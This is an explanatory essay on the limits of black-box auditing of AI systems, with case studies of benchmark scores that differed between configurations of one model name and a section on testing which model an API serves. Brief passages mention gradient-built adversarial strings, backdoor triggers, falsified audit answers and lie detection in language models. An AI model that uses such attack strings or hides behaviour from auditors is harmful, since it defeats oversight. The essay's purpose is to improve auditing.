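# The limits of black-box testing of AI systems

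## What black-box testing is and which limits are claimed for it

Black-box testing means sending inputs to an AI system and judging it by its outputs, without seeing the numbers inside the model, its training data or the code around it. Asking two chatbots the same question and comparing their answers is a simple example. Regulators, journalists, researchers and AI companies use thousands of questions and analyze the answers statistically.

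New York City requires one such test by law. Since 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using software that scores or screens job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 40% of the men who apply and 28% of the women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7. A summary of the audit must be made public. Auditors normally use an employer's past applications, but where there are too few, the city's rules allow test data, which can include made-up applicants. Nobody has to know how the software arrives at a score. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) use the law as their running example of an audit that may need nothing beyond inputs and outputs, because it concerns the tool's effect on different groups, not the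 process behind that effect.

### Audits and kinds of access

Cen and Alur broadly define an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. Tests supply only part of the evidence; *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also lists logs, monitoring records, data and documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires deep access to non-public information. Under this definition, a researcher who only queries a chatbot has made an assessment, which may be valuable, but not a frontier AI audit.

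The usual names for the kinds of access an auditor may have come partly from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that define it), its activations (the intermediate values it computes between input and output) and its gradients (which measure how a small change in one of those numbers would change the result). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Outside-the-box access covers the model's history and surroundings, including training data, source code, documents, deployment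 details and the company's own test results. An auditor could have extensive outside-the-box access without being able to look inside the model, or the reverse.

The boundaries between these kinds of access are less clear than their names suggest. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor runs any white-box procedure through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some fine-tuning as grey-box access. It also counts access as black-box when the evaluator may switch off the safety filters, read the model's raw reasoning or query a version without safety training. An evaluator with such permissions will learn very different things from a member of the public with a paid account, though both have black-box access. Outside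 researchers often have only the public's level of access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a company's own staff may see everything.

### What a query reaches

The product that a user reaches has several parts, of which the model is one:

- the weights;
- the numerical precision at which the provider stores and runs them (quantization, which means storing them at lower precision, makes a model cheaper to run and can change its answers);
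- the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages;
- filters, which screen what goes into the model and what comes out;
- tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code;
- the harness, the software around the model that feeds it tasks, manages its memory and runs its tools (many authors say "scaffold");
- the serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines and applies sampling settings, such as how much chance enters into the choice of each word.

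Together with their settings, these make up the system's configuration, and any part of it can determine the response to a query. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous bacterium and gets a refusal. The input filter may have caught the question before it reached the model. The system prompt may forbid the subject. Safety training may have shaped the weights so that the model declines, or the model may have written an answer that the output filter then replaced. The model may also lack the knowledge. The auditor sees the same refusal in every case, although it would be reassuring to learn that the model lacks the knowledge, whereas a refusal from the input filter is almost no evidence about the model.

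There is some direct evidence that the parts around the weights matter. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a test of three models, each under four scaffolds, with 180 scored cases in all. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on one measured property to the top of the scale but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. If the cases were spread evenly, each pairing of model and scaffold had only about 15, so the test could have missed an effect on GPT-4o. The Claude result is still enough to show that the same weights can get quite different scores. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that giving a model access to search also changed its output, and argues for testing the interfaces people use as well as the bare model.

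Testing all of a system's components together suits someone about to rely on the product, who needs to know how they behave in combination, but it makes a failure harder to explain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends this approach because companies often do not disclose the inner workings of their systems, the components may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would not represent the system in use. It also acknowledges that tools can make a result harder to interpret.

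### Three claims

We can write the system as a function, $y = F(x, c)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $c$ the configuration. A black-box tester chooses $x$ and sees $y$. Critics claim this leaves three gaps.

One limit is configuration mismatch, a difference between the configuration $c$ that the tester queried and the $c$ that people use. For example, an evaluator might test a model for two weeks, and the company might then release a later version with a new system prompt.

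Another claimed limit is coverage, the share of possible or expected inputs about which a test gives evidence. A chatbot may refuse a thousand plainly worded requests for help with a crime but comply with the next one because it is written as a poem.

The remaining gap is attribution, or finding which component of $c$ caused a failure. If an assistant that was courteous on Monday is abusive on Tuesday, a tester can confirm the change through queries but may not be able to tell whether new weights, an edited system prompt or a faulty server caused it.

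These limits don't necessarily apply to every test. A tester may well have the right configuration, a narrow enough set of inputs, or a clever enough comparison to find the cause. How often that happens, and how much damage each limit does when it applies, are empirical questions.

### The argument that queries are not enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, all publicly known outside audits of the most advanced systems had been black-box. They worried that this would become the standard, and that weak audits would lead people to trust systems more than they should. They based their argument on a survey of other people's results, not on an experiment.

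The first claimed limit is the number of possible inputs. There are $10^{40}$ ways to fill ten places from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and real prompts run much longer than ten words. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of these, so evaluators use rules of thumb to decide which inputs are relevant. Most of the rest is gibberish, but it can't be safely ignored, because white-box algorithms can use gradients to build strings that look meaningless to a person and still make a model misbehave. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from building such strings against an openly available model and then sending them to the closed models. Attackers could send these strings as ordinary queries, but could hardly have found them by querying the closed models alone.

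A black-box auditor also cannot study a system's parts separately, as engineers usually do with machines. For example, the auditor cannot study an input or output filter apart from the model it protects.

The results also depend on who wrote the queries. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning that the test inputs did not expose. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the system's answers to those inputs without fixing the flaw. Asking a language model to explain an answer does not solve this problem, because its explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

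Finally, findings from queries are of little use for repairing a model. The main remedy they allow is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may suppress only the symptom. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A defender of black-box audits could answer that repair is the developer's job, not the auditor's. If that is right, this complaint is much weaker, but the others are unaffected.

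### The argument that queries are the necessary minimum

Cen and Alur argue, largely by ruling out the alternatives, that only access to the trained model gives an auditor conclusive evidence about a system. The same training data can yield many different models, depending on the training method and on choices made along the way. The training procedure and the architecture without its weights also leave the final model undetermined. Models that share any of these can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The weakest form of access to the trained model is the ability to query it, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car without taking the engine apart.

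They add several practical advantages. Queries expose fewer trade secrets and less private data. The auditor can test situations that have not yet come up, including before release. And because the procedure does not depend on how the model works, one standard audit can be used on many models and still work if the architecture changes, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. In one of their examples, Facebook's ranking system around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", and the company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider who had seen the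 training objective could have challenged that choice early. The main disagreement is over how much access auditors should have by default. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because large-scale audits cannot be tailored to each system.

The results of a black-box audit show how an AI system would behave in practice only if the auditor queries the deployed configuration. Cen and Alur overreach when they say the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior, which they present as an advantage over auditing human recruiters, who can misreport how they would treat an application. The guarantee fails if the company changes the model between test and release, which Charnock and colleagues regard as a real possibility even within an evaluation period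 of 20 business days. It also fails if the auditor tests a bare model while customers use one with a system prompt and filters. Cen and Alur themselves list making sure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system as an open problem, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee.

A black-box audit also fails if the company falsifies its answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which shares an author with the work discussed above. A dishonest developer answered a query with the model's genuine response to another, carefully chosen input, and a detector had to spot the substitution. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no outputs, the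 detector stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. These were toy models with five-number inputs, and the detector judged one answer at a time, so an auditor who checked many answers against each other might do better than chance. Still, the simulation clearly shows that a black-box audit assumes faithful answers.

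### Showing a failure and showing that there is none

The dispute often merges two questions: whether a test can show that a failure exists, and whether it can show that none does.

Queries are very good at showing that a system can do something forbidden. A single input that makes it do so is proof for the configuration under test, and anyone with the same access can try to repeat the result. Casper and colleagues do not deny this. White-box methods may find the failure sooner, but once found, it counts as evidence without any theory of how the model works internally.

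The second question is harder, and the answer turns on what "no failure" means. Cen and Alur write a requirement on a system $f$ as $g(f) \le 0$ and give examples of different types. A limit on the difference between two groups' average outcomes looks like this:

$$g(f) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_2]\,\right| - \eta$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the groups and $\eta$ is the largest gap the auditor will accept. A limit on the worst harm over a set of inputs $S$ looks like this:

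$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta$$

where $\ell$ measures how harmful an output is. An average yields to sampling. In another of their experiments, with 1,650 small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues had a network estimate the gap between two groups. Going from 4 to 100 queries per estimate cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the network was reasonably large, while opening up the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs. A maximum is another matter, because the one input nobody tried may be the one that sets it.

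A claim about how rare failures are lies between these two. If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent random queries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. So after 3,000 queries without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. A product that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly a thousand times a day within that limit. The limit also holds only if the test queries resemble the real ones. It offers no protection against someone who deliberately searches for a bad input, or who planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger).

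The same distinction matters for New York's law. Its rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur observe that a significance test can only reject a starting assumption. If the auditor presumes that the hiring tool is fair, and it is fair, no amount of data will produce a significant result. The auditor could instead presume that the tool is unfair and leave the employer to supply enough evidence to reject that presumption. The law does not specify which presumption applies, and the choice matters because the first gives employers an incentive to hand over as little data as possible.

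To show that a model lacks some behavior, white-box access can in principle provide evidence that queries cannot. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who fears that a chatbot flatters its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against this sort of flattery than any number of sample conversations. They acknowledge that white-box tools are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

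Goyal and colleagues' experiment on lie detection in four large language models supports this. Access to activations from one hidden layer helped a lot: with 100 transcripts, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. With full access and all the data, it averaged 0.99 on the type of lie it was trained on but 0.67 on new types. Such a detector can catch familiar kinds of lies, but when it detects none, that is weak evidence that a model is honest.

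Even a sound result about averages can go out of date. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for bounding a language model's bias with few queries, and warns that the bounds are a certificate only for the chosen metric and inputs at one point in time. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust models and the software around them and as users change their habits.

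## One model name, several set-ups: benchmark scores of Llama 4, o3 and GPT-6 Astra

Benchmark tables normally list a score next to a model's name, but one name can cover several configurations. Companies use the same name for different sets of weights, offer the same weights with more or less computing per answer, and run them in different harnesses. A reader who assumes the score applies to the product on sale may be wrong even if nobody has lied. In three cases between December 2024 and September 2026, testers published scores for more than one configuration under a single name, and the scores differed widely.

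### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

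Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with downloadable weights and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version", a detail that was easy to overlook. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison reported the second-place ranking, then added a correction because the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

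The experimental version had its own label, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests after users complained. In these contests, the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version came fifth in LMArena's ranking with "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

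The ranks probably make the gap look bigger than it was, since the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little. But style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so length and formatting are unlikely to explain the whole drop to 32nd. Meta's tuning seems to have changed something else that voters liked.

LMArena said that Meta's reading of the site's policy wasn't what it expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that no rule expressly forbade customized versions. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many variants. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality people saw on services that hadn't yet stabilized their implementations. Faulty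 serving software could well explain some complaints about the released model, but it doesn't explain why Meta submitted a different one.

In a podcast interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Mark Zuckerberg later said that it had been relatively easy for his team to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun was leaving on bad terms, so his wording deserves some caution, but he and Zuckerberg agree that the high-scoring model was not the one Meta released.

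### Picking the best of many scores

Meta had also been testing far more models on the site than the public could see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million LMArena contests and identified 27 unnamed Meta variants in March 2025 alone, just before the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. A company could test several variants at once and never publish the scores of those it dropped. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

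Reporting only the best score inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits copies of one model whose true score is 1200, and luck in the voting moves each measured score up or down by 20 points with equal chance. One copy will score 1200 on average. If the company submits two, at least one of them gets 1220 three times out of four, so the better score averages 1210. With five copies, it averages almost 1219. The model hasn't improved at all. In general, if $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$, the variants have the same expected score, and the measurements contain any independent noise, then for two or more variants

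$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

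LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so their scores give no evidence of a difference in performance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which is that a company allowed to publish the 1069 and drop the 1052 can get a higher score from noise alone, even though the copies perform equally well.

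LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate it, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replies that the figure depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

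Luck alone could plausibly account for an estimate of that size. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 identical copies will score on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so LMArena's 11 points correspond to a standard error of about 5. The margins in the Aya-Vision-8B experiment were roughly ±20 points, implying a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of its contests, which few users would notice, but an extra 20 points could still move it past several competitors on a crowded leaderboard.

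New votes don't erase real differences between variants. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is reasonable if "best" means what LMArena's voters prefer and the company then releases the winner, but Meta released a different version of Maverick from the winner. In its first reply to the paper, quoted by Willison, LMArena said that it publishes scores only for publicly released models. The experimental Maverick had been an exception that same month. Willison also complained that the reply ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep only the highest score.

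Arena has since tightened its rules. Its current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a leaderboard score for an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release to the public. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. Arena also marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which removes most of the effect of luck. Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

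### The o3 of December 2024 and the o3 of April 2025

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI first demonstrated it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 in December 2024 and the released model in April 2025, both times on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the internet.

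| Model | Computing setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | low | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | high (about 172 times as much) | 87.5% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | low | 41% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | medium | 53% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | high | too few answers to score |

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called the December result a surprising and important step and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024). Four months later, the publicly released o3 solved about half as many puzzles as the preview had, each at its low setting.

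ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the preview and released versions of o3, based largely on information from OpenAI. The released version was a different model. It accepted images, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. OpenAI also did not offer customers as much computing per answer as the preview had used.

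Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each of these differences contributed to the lower score. More computing helped both versions. The preview gained 12 points with 172 times as much, and the released model gained 12 when it went from the low to the medium computing setting. But ARC Prize never had results for both versions at the same computing budget, or for one version trained with and without the benchmark's puzzles.

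Even the word "low" seems to have meant different things for the two models. Willison reports that the preview cost $6,677 at its low setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 per puzzle. ARC Prize gave no price for the high setting, but if cost rose in proportion to computing, the same 400 puzzles would have cost about $1.15 million. The released o3 cost $1.22 per puzzle at low and $2.52 at medium on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's harder successor. Dollars are a rough guide to computing because prices per word can change between versions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the preview used much more computing at "low" than the released model did.

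At its high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, which would look like a near match for the preview. ARC Prize kept the score off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were also the most accurate, so the 37 puzzles were probably easier than the rest. Counting all the missing answers as wrong gives about 30%, and counting them all as right gives about 93%. The medium run was missing only seven answers, which ARC Prize marked as wrong, so the true score could be anywhere from 53% to 60%.

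ARC Prize was open about the difference between the two models. It gave the preview a separate name, published the released model's scores within about a week of its release, and said that OpenAI had confirmed the change of model. Even so, someone who remembered only "o3 scored 88%" would have badly overestimated the released model.

### GPT-6 Astra and two harnesses on one day

With o3, the weights and the computing budget changed together. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it kept the model the same and changed the harness. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which human testers can solve. A model has to find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

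ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on unpublished games at six settings for reasoning effort, with the total cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
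| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra retains none of its reasoning except any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long.

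OpenAI had been complaining about the benchmark's official harness since July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning, and compacting older messages instead of dropping them, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth.

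OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the general point. The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less at every effort setting, so a bigger budget can't explain the higher scores. When Astra solved a game at the same effort setting in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and were about 3.66 times faster.

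It is less clear which of the two features raised Astra's score. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Compaction may matter more than the July account suggests, or "none" may not switch off everything in the reasoning state. ARC Prize did not publish runs with only one of the features.

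ARC Prize defends both scores on the grounds that they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies when each gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use retained reasoning and compaction, so the Provider Adapter score of 99.9% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra in those products. The Standard score of 62.7% is more relevant for ranking Astra against another company's model, unless ARC Prize has run that model with its own maker's adapter.

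Many readers saw neither comparison. The most widely shared one set Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large improvement. The opening of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without naming a harness. The page also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who says that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the quotation doesn't mention that this result also came from the Provider Adapter.

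The 99.9% is also the best of six scores. The other five runs with the Provider Adapter scored between 96.7% and 98.6%, so picking the highest added only a point or two. ARC Prize published all six scores, so readers can check this.

### What a test report has to state

Someone relying on a published score needs to know whether the tested system had different weights, a different computing budget or a different harness. If the weights were different, no setting will reproduce the result, and people who downloaded Maverick could not turn it into the version that came second. If the budget was different, users can match it by paying for more computing, but only if the company sells that much, which OpenAI did not do with the released o3. A developer can often copy a harness, and OpenAI recommends the two memory settings to anyone who builds on its models.

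To tell these apart, a reader needs to know at least:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the public can use that same version;
- the effort setting, together with the tokens or money spent;
- the harness, including its prompts, its tools and what it lets the model remember;
- how many variants, settings and runs the company or the tester tried, and how they chose the published score;
- how the tester marked answers, including missing ones, and how large the margin of error is.

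A report of an effort setting should include the actual spending, because a higher setting can cost less. In both harnesses, Astra's run at "max" cost less than its run at "none", presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. Marking rules also affect scores. Shortly after the Llama 4 release, the testing company Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The models themselves had not changed, but The Decoder reports that the new rule raised Llama 4 Scout, which is smaller than Maverick, from 36 to 43 on the company's index and Maverick by only one point.

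Some of this information now appears next to the scores. ARC Prize says it will report results from both harnesses with clear labels. Entries for October 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* include "Claude Haiku 5.5 (High)", which gives the effort setting, and an Nvidia model marked "NVFP4", a format that stores numbers in four bits. A tester can download public weights and know exactly which model produced the score, but with a closed model the tester has to rely on the company's word, even with Arena's written confirmation.

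## Checking which model an API serves

Most people who build on a large language model never have a copy of it. Their software sends text to an API, an interface through which one program requests work from another, and gets text back. The request and the bill both name a model, but the customer can't inspect the machine that holds the weights. This is often true even when the weights are public. Gao, Liang and Guestrin note in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that most users of Llama 3.1 405B have to go through another company because the model is too big for them to run.

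Meta's leaderboard version of Maverick had its own label. But a provider can change the weights at an endpoint, the internet address where it serves a model to paying users, without changing the label.

Providers have several reasons to make such changes, and only some are dishonest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point to the savings from quantization and from substituting a smaller model, such as Llama 3.1 70B for the 405B version. A provider may also reroute requests to another variant when the requested one is busy. Gao and colleagues also list watermarking (a statistical pattern in the text that lets the provider recognise it later) and mistakes in applying sampling settings. An update to the serving software can change the answers even if the weights stay the same. Relays, which resell access to many companies' models, have an especially direct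 incentive to cheat, because a relay that charges for an expensive model and forwards the request to a cheap one keeps the difference.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. The answers gave a family name such as Gemma, but identified the model's size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama made even the family name unreliable. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 answers from each. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although earlier work had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

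### Comparing two sets of answers

One answer provides almost no evidence of which model an API serves, because the same model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Gao and colleagues therefore compare many answers at once. Their method, Model Equality Testing, is a two-sample test, a standard statistical way to check whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

The auditor first needs to run a trusted copy of the model on their own machines, using, for example, the weights Meta published. The auditor then sends the same prompts to the copy and to the endpoint, with the same sampling settings, and collects several answers to each prompt. In the main experiment, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. The copy and the endpoint each produced 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens, an average of ten per fragment, and the test compared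 the two sets.

The next step is to score how alike two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues use a string kernel that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If one begins "The bank was founded in" and the other "The bank was based in", and each word is one token, they match in four positions out of five. The distance between the two sources, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

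$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, $P$ the trusted copy and $Q$ the endpoint. The first term is the average similarity of two answers from the copy, the second is the average similarity of two answers from the endpoint, and the third compares one answer from each. If both sources behave identically, the terms cancel. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour in one word. The copy says red 70% of the time and blue 30%, while the endpoint says red 40% and blue 60%. Two answers from the copy agree 58% of the time, two from the endpoint 52%, and one from each 46%. The distance is $0.58 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.46 = 0.18$.

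Two samples from the same model will differ a little, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance alone can produce. One way to find out is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recompute the distance, repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. An auditor with plenty of access to the trusted copy can instead repeatedly draw both samples from it and measure the distance between them, which may detect smaller differences.

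The kernel compares answers position by position, so it misses some differences between models. For example, the distance is zero between a model that outputs "red car" or "blue bus" with equal chance and one that outputs "red bus" or "blue car" with equal chance. Passing this test therefore can't prove that two models are the same.

A test's power is the chance that it flags a difference that really exists. Across quantization and watermarking, the median power was 77.4%, but the results varied enormously between models. The table gives the share of tests that flagged a compressed copy:

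| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test also flagged unaltered copies about 5% of the time, as designed, so a detection rate of 6% or 8% means it found almost nothing. It was much better at detecting a different model. It caught every swap except some within the Llama family, where it caught about 75% of swaps between the closest pairs. It also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from an encyclopedia.

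In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if, in at least half of ten repeated tests, its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon Bedrock. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection.

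Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Its answers also varied too little, with the same city, publisher and year in all three sample continuations of a book citation. A lower temperature, which makes word choice less random, could produce this pattern without any change to the weights, but the test can't confirm that. A flagged API doesn't necessarily give worse answers. On coding tasks, the distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

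### Stable mistakes as a fingerprint

Customers can't download Claude or GPT, and relays sell access to both. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", introduces a test of which model a relay is serving. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, so those answers make it hard to tell the models apart. If a fact is too obscure, a model's answer may change each time. The test uses questions between these extremes, to which one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others often give a different one.

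To build a fingerprint, the auditor has the reference model propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and the half-lives of drugs. The auditor then asks for each fact again under different settings and keeps the questions that get consistent answers. Usually the auditor also drops any question that a small, cheap model answers the same way. One question kept for GPT-5.4 was about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, with a stored answer of 126 °C.

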